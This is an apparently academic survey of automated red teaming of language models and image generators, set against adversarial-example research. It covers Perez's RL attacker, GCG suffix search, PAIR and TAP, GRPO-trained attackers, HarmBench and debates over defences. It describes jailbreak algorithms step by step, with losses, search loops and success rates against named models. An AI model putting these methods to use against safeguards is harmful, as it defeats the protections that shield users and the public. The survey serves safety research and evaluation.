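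For the third method, the researchers trained the attacker on the questions that had worked. It succeeded about as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

The fourth method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The attacker's reward was −log(1 − r), which rises steeply as the classifier becomes more certain that a reply is offensive. A penalty discouraged the attacker from straying too far from how it wrote before this training. The run with the weakest penalty had a success rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", which shows that a high success rate can come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly.

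With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those written by the paid workers and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. But about 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures and that developers should use both.

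The method can miss harmful replies for two reasons. The attacking model rarely generates questions about subjects that are scarce in its training data, and the classifier may not detect some kinds of harm. If no question draws a harmful reply, Perez and colleagues count this as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of questions tested.

### Searching for tokens that lead to agreement

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method from Zou and colleagues, uses the target model's gradients to improve, step by step, a single suffix that is added after a harmful request. In the zero-shot method, the questions do not become more effective as the search goes on.

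The attacker first needs a loss. Zou and colleagues chose one that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin by briefly agreeing to the request and restating it. They expected a model that had begun this way to go on to give the content it would otherwise refuse. Without the restatement, a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. A loss based on one particular harmful answer would ignore the many others that would serve the attacker equally well, and each request would need its own target answer.

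Let x be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let t₁, …, t_H be the tokens of the chosen opening. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the opening has four tokens. A model inclined to refuse might give the first a probability of 0.001 and each of the others, once the reply has started that way, a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 7.2, nearly all of it from the first token. If a suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0.

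GCG lowers the loss by repeating these steps:

1. For every position in the suffix, use the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would change the loss. This is the same estimate that HotFlip makes for characters.
2. Keep the k most promising replacements at each position.
3. Build a batch of B new suffixes, each with one swap drawn at random from those shortlists.
4. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the suffix with the lowest actual loss.

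The last step is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. Testing every swap would take too long. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single swaps, and a batch of 512 tests fewer than one in a thousand.

Most of these steps came from earlier work. One earlier method tested replacements at only one position per round, whereas GCG considers every position at once. The earlier method made Vicuna output a specified harmful text exactly 25% of the time, and GCG did so 88% of the time.

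To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses across several requests and several open models. The search began with one request and added another each time the current suffix worked on all the requests so far. Against 2023 models, the resulting attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suggest that the OpenAI models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

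The loss measures agreement as a stand-in for harm. A reply can open by agreeing to the request and still contain nothing harmful, so researchers still need a judge to check the full text.

### Revising a prompt after each reply

GCG needs the model's weights, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, wanted an automatic version of what people do when they write jailbreaks. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only the target's replies. It works as a loop:

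1. An attacker model receives the harmful objective and writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge scores the prompt and reply.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again.

The attacker receives the full history of its attempts, but the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. PAIR relies on the attacker's ability to interpret a refusal and revise the prompt to try to get around it, rather than on a gradient. The researchers instruct the attacker to use logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play.

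Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. They ran 30 separate conversations for each target behaviour and allowed three attempts in each, so PAIR used at most 90 queries per behaviour, while their GCG runs used about 256,000. PAIR found at least one successful prompt for 88% of the 100 behaviours on Vicuna, 73% on Google's Gemini Pro, 48% on GPT-4 and 4% on Llama-2. It found none on Claude 2.1.

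*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR from a single line of revisions to a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every current prompt, and an evaluator model deletes those that have drifted off topic. TAP sends the rest to the target and stops if one succeeds. Otherwise it keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

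The check for drift is needed because the easiest way to avoid a refusal is to ask for something harmless. If the objective is to learn how to cut down a stop sign, a prompt about repairing a fallen one will get a helpful answer that is no use to the attacker.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed each part of the method to test how much it contributes. The table gives the results on GPT-4 Turbo for 50 requests from AdvBench. The success rate is the share of requests for which the method found at least one jailbreak.

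| Method | Requests broken at least once | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching raised the success rate more than the off-topic check did. Without branching, the method succeeded on far fewer requests, even with 40 separate runs at each one. Removing the off-topic check more than doubled the number of queries and lowered the success rate somewhat. The researchers think that harmless prompts sometimes filled all ten places and pushed out the ones still directed at the objective.

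TAP also beat PAIR on GPT-4o, succeeding on 94% of requests to PAIR's 78%, and on Claude 3 Opus, by 60% to 24%. This style of attack rarely worked on the smallest Llama-2 chat model, where even TAP's better search succeeded on only 4% of requests.

### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker's weights unchanged, so information gathered about a target during one request doesn't carry over to the next. Reinforcement learning retains that information by updating the weights. The attacker writes prompts, the target replies, a judge scores the replies, and training makes the kinds of prompts that scored well more likely. The judge can be any program that returns a number, and the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients.

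Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used a recent version of this training called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker makes several attempts at the same objective, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, their rewards are the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

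This is a serious problem early in training, when most attempts fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore used graded scores between 0 and 1. They also rewarded the attacker for the quality of its prompts, including whether the prompts stayed faithful to the objective. In conversations with several turns, the attacker received the target's reply before writing each new message and got a separate reward for every turn. The trained attackers also worked on models they had not been trained against. Removing a model's safety training did not automatically make it a good attacker, which suggests that finding another model's weaknesses is a separate skill.

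### Keeping the attacks varied

Perez and colleagues' attacker, with its questions about being invisible, had already shown the main weakness of this approach. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct it by dividing the work. A language model first produced thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply met it. The researchers then trained an attacker to pursue those goals, making several attempts at each, with the reward

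R = R_success × R_example × R_novelty × R_length.

The second factor rewards the attacker for staying close to a sample attack for the goal, and applies only to its first attempt. The third applies to later attempts and rewards differences from the earlier ones:

R_novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

The last factor penalises long prompts, since an attacker could otherwise raise its novelty score by adding irrelevant text. Because the factors are multiplied together, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. If the other factors equal 1, an attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty earns 0.09, while one with 0.6 for each earns 0.36.

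One version of the method measures novelty only in an attack's style or tactics, after removing the part of the text's numerical representation that reflects the attack's goal. Beutel and colleagues compared their attackers with two earlier kinds, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. One was trained for success alone, as in Perez and colleagues' work. The other used the reward from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which penalises attacks that resemble previous ones. The success rate is the share of test cases whose replies a moderation classifier flagged, and higher variety scores mean the attacks differed more from each other.

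| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, novelty of tactics | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

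The new attackers succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were much more varied. However, they largely ignored their assigned goals and had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier in more ways. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker that made single attempts and 3% for those that made repeated attempts.

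The method worked better for prompt injections, where the only measure of success was a question specific to each goal. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, because a reply that is right for one user may be wrong for another. Training with these questions raised the success rate from 2% to as much as 42% of test cases, with little loss of overall variety.

Getting automated attackers to produce varied prompts remains an unsolved problem in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers' prompts became more alike as training went on, and that two recent remedies didn't prevent this. Padmakumar and colleagues found that explicitly rewarding variety sometimes helped but made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

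### Attackers that accept new goals

Most trained attackers learn from a classifier that recognises familiar kinds of harmful content. Such a classifier may not detect when a coding assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist, which a criminal could create and fill with malware. Padmakumar and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, wanted an attacker that could produce attacks to elicit any unwanted behaviour described in plain language.

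In their system, a large language model turns the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a checklist for judging replies. The attacker receives an example and a disguise and writes a prompt. It earns a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds according to the checklist, 0 if it fails and −0.2 if its output is so badly formatted that no attack can be extracted. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the attacker on more than 36,000 such instructions. Beutel and colleagues had used an attacker without safety training because a safety-trained model might refuse to take part, but Qwen3-8B had been through safety training and still learned the task.

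The attacker's training carried over to new goals, but helped much less there than on the kinds of goals it had trained on. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% of test cases on familiar goals, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on new goals. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals while fixed programs checked the new ones. The attacker never succeeded on some new goals because the generated instructions no longer matched what the program checked.

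Researchers also use reinforcement learning to find adversarial perturbations. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to rewrite text while preserving its meaning. The attacker cut the target model's accuracy on natural language inference to 2% within 20 queries. Reinforcement learning can therefore train an attacker for either kind of attack, depending on the reward.

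### Comparing the methods

Success rates reported by different research teams are hard to compare. Chao and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 2% of harmful behaviours against the smallest Llama-2 chat model. Mehrotra and colleagues list 54% for the same attack and model, but they used different requests and a different judge. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine ways of testing attacks in earlier work, and designed HarmBench to replace them with a single method.

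In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. The methods included GCG, PAIR, TAP, two of Perez and colleagues' ways of writing questions and a set of jailbreaks written by people. No attack worked well on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. GCG was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2, where about 30% of its test cases succeeded. A developer who had tried only PAIR or TAP might have thought those models nearly secure. Testing a defence against only one attack can also mislead, because a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG improved less against PAIR and TAP.

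They also found no relation between size and robustness within a model family. They tested six families, with models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, against four attacks. Success rates were similar within each family but differed widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter much more than size. Copyright was again an exception, since the largest models reproduced protected text more often, perhaps because the smaller ones couldn't memorize it.

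Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on human ratings became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The other three types of model they tested showed no such trend. They used human attackers and tested only Anthropic's models, whereas HarmBench used mostly automated attacks on models from many developers. The earlier result may therefore apply to one company's training method but not to large models in general.

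### Red teaming image generators

The same definition of red teaming applies to text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written description. The reply f(x) is then an image, and the judge has to recognise harmful images.

*ART* (2024) describes a system that searches for harmless descriptions that cause an image generator to produce harmful pictures. Its purpose is to protect people from violent or sexual images they never meant to ask for. The search starts with a request for a picture of a cat, a category of harm and some related keywords. A language model, the writer, rewrites the request, and the image generator draws the result. A second model that can read images, the guide, compares the picture with the description and suggests changes for the writer's next attempt. After a set number of rounds, separate classifiers check every description and picture. An attempt succeeds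 only if they classify the description as safe and the picture as harmful.

To train the writer and the guide, the researchers searched a public gallery and found about 15,600 descriptions that passed three text filters but had produced images that at least one image filter flagged. The trained system succeeded 56%, 58% and 63% of the time on three popular open-source image generators.

Unlike most red-teaming methods, *ART* restricts the input to harmless descriptions. This limits only what the text contains, so the writer can still move any distance from the original cat. The restriction also strengthens the case for testing outputs directly, because a filter that blocks harmful requests would let these descriptions through.

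Image generators with added safeguards are vulnerable too. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to extend harmless descriptions, then tested the extended descriptions on four generators that their developers had modified to avoid sexual or violent content. Between 21% and 74% of them produced prohibited images, depending on the generator and the type of content.

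## Three views of how the two problems are related

The two kinds of attack share many methods, but a defence against one may do nothing against the other, so the problems are not the same. Some researchers treat perturbations and red teaming as distinct problems. Others see a single problem that has become harder as models have become more general. A third group argues that research should define attacks by what real attackers do, and that these attackers have rarely had a reason to keep their changes to inputs small.

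### Two distinct problems

Mazeika and colleagues call automated red teaming a distinct problem in an appendix to HarmBench. They compare it with perturbation research on five points.

| | Adversarial perturbations | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | A change to an existing input | A whole test case, composed from scratch |
| Inputs allowed | Those that keep the original meaning | Any input |
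| Size of the change | Bounded | Unbounded |
| Effect of adversarial training | Makes the model smoother | Restricts the outputs the model can produce |
| Usual target | Classifiers | Generative models |

The first three contrasts follow from what the attacker wants. A red-teaming attacker wants a particular output and has no original input to stay close to.

The difference in training has the same origin. To resist perturbations, a classifier must give the same answer throughout a small region around each input. This makes the classifier smoother, but it can still use every label where that label is correct. A model that resists red teaming must stop producing certain outputs whatever the prompt. Smoothness alone would not achieve this, because a chatbot that gave the same weapon-building instructions however a user worded the request would be smooth but unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues add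 that several earlier teams had trained language models for smoothness, but very few had trained them against automated red teaming.

The distinction here is between two problems, and the same algorithm can be used for both. One of the attacks in HarmBench adapts the search for universal triggers, which began as a way to fool text classifiers. The last row of the table also describes only a tendency. *Silent Guardian*, for example, makes limited changes to a given passage, but it targets a generative model.

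Robey also notes that an attacker can perturb almost any image, harmless or not, whereas jailbreaks such as GCG's start from a request for objectionable content. This affects how researchers measure how much a defence harms ordinary performance. With images, they can compare a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures before and after defensive training, and greater robustness often lowers that accuracy. Robey finds it less clear what ordinary performance means for a defended chatbot, because attacks and everyday requests are different kinds of input. His point applies better to jailbreaks than to red teaming in general, because few of the questions that Perez and colleagues generated were offensive, and some red-teaming methods for image generators use only harmless descriptions.

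### One problem in a harder setting

The opposite view goes back to *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, a paper from the summer of 2023 by Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others. The paper set out to unify research on adversarial examples with research on alignment, which here means making chatbots helpful and harmless. It starts from the claim that for almost any behaviour of a neural network, such as giving a wrong label or a toxic reply, an attacker can construct an input that causes it.

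To test this, the researchers optimised images to attack language models that can also read pictures. The images made the models produce toxic text. This experiment doesn't fit into either column of HarmBench's table, because the attack changes pixels but succeeds when the model produces harmful language. The researchers concluded that safety training is unlikely to remove such risks if it ignores inputs that an attacker has optimised.

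If the two problems are one, the history of image research suggests how hard it will be to solve. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial robustness, yet an attacker who has an image classifier's weights can still find adversarial examples easily. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this inference, describing adversarial training as the basic defence in both fields and warning that training might never make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who thinks the problems are distinct has less reason to accept the image research as evidence about chatbots.

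Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, state the view most directly. They call jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of "the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. During that decade, leading conferences published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. The original tests had been too weak. They conclude that a convincing test needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, and an attacker with plenty of computing power.

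Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this lesson since they turned to language models. Many test their defences on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or run a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, and they think such defences are tested less well than defences in adversarial machine learning were ten years earlier.

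Schwinn and colleagues trace the same history to the goals researchers set themselves. Many focused on improving a target metric and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation. Their improvised defences seemed to work until someone tested them properly, and the field made little measurable progress. Schwinn and colleagues want research on language models to have simpler objectives that other teams can measure and reproduce.

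### Why the setting is harder

Rando and colleagues give the fullest account of what has changed. They argue that problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with classifiers.

A successful attack is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier, partly because a chatbot has no single task. An attack on a classifier succeeds by making it fail at its one task. A chatbot's developers want it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and people can disagree about whether a given reply is harmful.

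The attacker may also have more power over a language model than over an image classifier. Image researchers often let the attacker see a classifier's weights but not change them, because an attacker who could retrain the classifier could simply make it inaccurate. With language models, changing the weights is a serious form of attack. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or remove parts of it. The attacker only needs the harmful information and doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities.

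Solving the problem is harder because neither attackers nor defenders have a good mathematical objective to optimize. No loss function measures harm directly, so attackers use substitutes such as the one in GCG. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than algorithms do.

This hurts defenders too, since they can't automatically generate the worst attacks for training or testing. Rando and colleagues think defences with principled foundations are unlikely while the attacker's goals and limits remain undefined. Current defences include training on attacks that have already succeeded and adding separate classifiers to detect misuse. Researchers can't formally analyse how much security any of them provides.

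The same lack of definitions makes evaluation difficult. Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's output is harmful, which Rando and colleagues describe as circular. If a defence filters outputs much as the judge does, it can score almost perfectly and still let through everything the judge misses. A model can also achieve perfect safety by refusing every request, so researchers also have to measure its usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies change their models without announcing it, which makes results harder to reproduce because a second team may be unable to tell whether it is testing the same system.

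These difficulties affect some attacks more than others. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal in a prompt injection is often clear. If the goal is to make an AI agent send an unauthorised email, researchers can check whether it sent one. But the possible attacks remain just as hard to limit, because the instructions can take almost any form and the agent may read outside material many times during a task.

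Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state why they are studying an attack. If the purpose is to protect real systems, they think demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem can be worthwhile, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. If the purpose is scientific understanding, they want researchers to choose smaller problems with formal definitions, as image researchers did when they limited the size of a perturbation. They mention, for example, allowing jailbreaks only as a fixed-length prefix or limiting how far an attacker may modify a sentence.

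Rando and colleagues accept that robustness to small image perturbations remains unsolved after more than a decade, even though the problem is formally defined. But with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and a known correct label, researchers could at least show that a proposed defence had failed. They also argue that if the field can't solve carefully limited problems, it has little chance with the broader ones.

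### The argument that jailbreaks are easier to stop

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion about difficulty, and Rando and colleagues discuss their argument. A good image classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and must never give that label to a picture of a cat. Its developers can't remove the label, because it is sometimes correct. By contrast, a chatbot should never produce instructions for building explosives, whatever the user types. Its developers therefore only need to make a set of outputs unavailable, rather than work out the right answer to every possible prompt.

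This argument is consistent with the contrast that Mazeika and colleagues draw between smoother predictions and restricted outputs. On this view, an attacker may have unlimited ways to write a prompt, but that is a smaller problem than it first seems, because a defence that checks only the reply can ignore how the prompt was written.

Rando and colleagues reply that the set of forbidden outputs is hard to define because the same dangerous knowledge can appear in many forms. A user can also split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions and combine the answers, so that no single reply contains anything a developer would want to forbid. Mazeika and colleagues note a related weakness in output filters: a jailbroken model can help a user get past the filter by writing its reply in code.

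Other researchers have tried to stop harmful outputs earlier, by looking for patterns in a model's internal activity that precede unwanted behaviour and blocking the behaviour when those patterns appear. Rando and colleagues are sceptical of this approach too. Image researchers once used similar methods to detect adversarial pictures, but newer attacks defeated those methods. Studies of language models have already found that blocking internal patterns doesn't reliably prevent the behaviour.

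The argument is also much weaker for prompt injections. An email assistant can't have a rule against sending email, since sending email is its job. Whether a message is a mistake depends on what the user asked for, just as the label "guacamole" is a mistake only for some pictures. The idea that it is enough for a model never to say certain things works best for content that is dangerous no matter who has it.

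### Rules set by realistic attackers

The view that studies should base their rules on real attackers is older than research on chatbot jailbreaks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined security-motivated defences against small perturbations. Well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the ordinary data and may change it by no more than ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

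They also considered the examples that researchers commonly gave. In one, an attacker makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. In another, a fraudster alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who looked at the cheque would notice that the amounts didn't match, so an ordinary forgery might work better. People who write malicious software do want to evade detection, but they have no reason to limit themselves to a few changes in a randomly chosen program. They can rewrite as much of the code as they like, as long as it still works.

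The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change under all the standard norms. Raising the limit to allow such shifts would also allow changes that anyone would notice.

They also object that an attacker may not need a perturbation. Under rules that assign the attacker a random picture, the attacker can submit it unchanged and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Its success rate is the classifier's ordinary error rate, which many defences increase. Researchers usually require the original picture to be correctly classified, which excludes such cases, but a real attacker who only wants an error has no reason to follow that requirement.

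Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, offered a different view of this trade-off in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method finds errors that make up a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, but it finds them reliably. Goodfellow therefore wanted researchers to estimate how often a system will face an attacker. Suppose that a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by a percentage points and lowers the error rate under attack by b percentage points. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

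p · b > (1 − p) · a, or p > a / (a + b).

A defence called adversarial logit pairing improved performance under attack by about 13 times as much as it reduced performance on ordinary inputs. Even so, it made sense only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs, or about one in 14, and used the kind of perturbation that the researchers had assumed.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the budget. Mądry and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits legible and changed only the background, without limit, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They then drew a line across each image at a random angle. This attack doesn't use the classifier's weights, and with it they typically found an error within six attempts.

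The result is awkward for anyone who hopes to make progress through smaller, formal problems. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences mostly optimised the chosen metric directly and didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. A defence against jailbreaks of a fixed length could have the same weakness. Gilmer and colleagues didn't want researchers to abandon small perturbations altogether, but suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

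Goodfellow (2018) has also argued for a broader definition of "adversarial example", a term he coined while helping to write Szegedy and colleagues' paper. He prefers to apply it to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, even if the change is large or easy to see. Under this definition, a jailbreak is an adversarial example if a harmful reply counts as an error.

The problems may look harder only because researchers have stopped studying artificial ones and begun to deal with real attackers. On this view, which Rando and colleagues present as an alternative to their own, the unlimited search in red teaming corrects an old mistake.

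Microsoft's AI red team made a more recent version of the argument in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning detector for phishing sites, which imitate trusted ones. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. A commercial product also contains much more than a model, so an effective attack may combine weaknesses in several of its parts.

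This argument counts against some automated red teaming as well as small perturbations. The Microsoft team observes that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than suffixes like those GCG produces. If realism is the standard, researchers have to both remove the limit on the input and ask whether anyone would search for inputs that way. The team does use automation, because it has too many products to test by hand, and it also studies ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

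*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution. It examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on what the activity should cover or how to judge its results. Organisers more often looked for "harmful" behaviour in general than for a specific risk, hoping this would lead to varied attacks. But some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area because harmful replies were easy to get there. Most of these exercises relied on people, so the findings apply only partly to automated methods. They do show that a test can allow any input and still fail to describe a realistic attacker, the same fault that Gilmer and colleagues found with small perturbations.

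### Where the views part

Many researchers hold parts of more than one view. Nasr and colleagues say that attacks on language models belong to the same family of problems as adversarial examples, but they conclude that evaluating defences now has more in common with computer security, where experts usually craft attacks by hand for a particular defence, with help from software. Image classifiers were unusual because algorithms that needed little compute, such as projected gradient descent, broke defences far more effectively than any person could. On language models, expert humans routinely did better than automated attacks, although researchers who had moved on from image classifiers expected automation to succeed again. Mazeika and colleagues call the problems distinct, but they still cite the failure of earlier image defences to explain why a defence must face adaptive attacks.

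The remaining disagreements concern five points:

1. Limits on the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues treat the absence of limits as part of what makes red teaming a separate problem. Rando and colleagues would restore limits for scientific work, while Gilmer and colleagues would derive them from real threats.
2. Strength of the search. Mazeika and colleagues think that an existing set of attacks can give a good indication of how robust a model is. Nasr and colleagues insist on new attacks for each defence, including attacks by people.
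3. Effect of training. Google DeepMind's researchers describe the same basic training loop for both kinds of attack, but Mazeika and colleagues expect it to smooth a classifier's predictions and to restrict a generative model's outputs.
4. Measurement of success. A perturbation either changes the correct label or doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether a judge can give red teaming a comparably reliable measure.
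5. Guarantees. Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a principled defence without formal limits on the attacker. If a model need only avoid certain outputs, a guarantee might be possible without limiting the inputs at all.

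## Whether an attack needs a starting input and a limit on change

An attack on an image classifier needs a limit on change because a large enough change, such as swapping a cat for a dog, changes the correct answer. A limit also saves researchers from checking labels by hand. People could label each altered picture, as they did with the altered sentences in AdvGLUE, but a single attack may try hundreds of versions. Every picture within a small enough limit should have the same label as the original, so a program can count the errors.

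Rando and colleagues describe resistance to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that withstands changes within the budget may still fail on the many inputs outside it.

Red teaming usually has no limit on change because testers can judge harm from the output. Rando and colleagues note that successful jailbreaks include social engineering, improbable suffixes, very long inputs and random alterations to the text. No useful measure of distance would put all of these close to an ordinary request.

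However, whether failure depends on the input is a separate question from whether the attacker faces a limit. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The phone should unlock only for that face, so the correct response depends on the input, yet the thief can hold anything up to the camera. Researchers still know that unlocking is an error, because the owner isn't there. They don't need to limit the input as long as they know the right response to everything the thief could show.

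### Five levels of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they have to start from an input someone else chose, and by what the finished input must look like or do.

| Level | Starting input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A version that nobody could tell from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Any altered version that keeps the content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
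| Non-suspicious input | None | Anything a person would take for a real input | An advertisement hides a command that makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | None | Anything that carries a required message or function | A spammer gets an advertisement past a filter |
| Unconstrained input | None | Anything | A thief unlocks a stolen phone |

The pirate showing the boxing match can make visible changes to the video because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a recording of someone's television screen. The changes only have to leave the match watchable. A spammer has even more freedom if any advertisement will do, but one who has to deliver a particular message is closer to the pirate's position.

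An attacker's level can also depend on whether anyone is watching or listening. The hidden command has to sound innocent only if someone is listening and the voice assistant doesn't announce what it is about to do. Otherwise the attacker can play any sound. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about cameras that look for people banned from a building. A banned visitor needs a disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face if guards are on patrol, but otherwise can use anything that fools the cameras.

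The standard image attack, which changes each pixel by at most a few brightness steps, comes closest to the first level. Attacks on text classifiers such as HotFlip and TextFooler are on the second, because readers can see a typo or an odd synonym but should still give the text the same label. Red teaming as Mazeika and colleagues define it is on the fifth. *ART*, which searches only for harmless descriptions that lead an image generator to draw something harmful, is nearer the third.

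Spam is on the fourth level because the email has to contain the spammer's advertisement. A jailbreak doesn't belong there, because the attacker wants particular content in the model's reply, and the prompt itself can say anything. The judge enforces the requirement on the reply.

Most of Gilmer and colleagues' everyday examples are in the middle three levels. Perturbation research has focused on the first two and red teaming on the last, so neither field's usual rules describe a spammer or a hidden voice command very well.

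### Is a jailbreak suffix a perturbation?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request, is the hardest case for a sharp division between the fields. Suppose that x is the request, s is the suffix and "refuse" is the correct label. The attack succeeds if

f(x + s) ≠ refuse.

A suffix attack has the same form as a perturbation attack. The attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and adds a fixed number of tokens, leaving the original request unchanged. A person reading the result would still see a request that the model should refuse. This fixed form lets some researchers certify models against suffixes of limited length.

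Mazeika and colleagues' list of methods supports this description. Seven of the sixteen methods they ran on text-only models optimise a suffix, and another inserts the request into jailbreak templates that people wrote. The contrast they draw between perturbations and test cases that an attacker optimises from scratch fits PAIR or Perez and colleagues' question-writing models much better than it fits GCG.

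In image attacks, ε keeps the correct answer fixed, and suffix attacks also need a way to do this. GCG uses a target reply that restates the request, and TAP's off-topic check serves a similar purpose. Neither limits how much the prompt may change, but both are meant to ensure that the model's compliance would still be a failure.

The main argument against calling a suffix a perturbation is that the attacker has no reason to respect the limit. If 20 extra tokens don't work, the attacker can add 200 or rewrite the request, and a harmful reply still counts as a success. In image research, the limit is part of the problem and an attack that exceeds it has failed, whereas the suffix length in GCG is a setting of one algorithm. The two-label description also leaves out part of what the attacker wants, because a reply that agrees to help but gives nothing harmful is not a success.

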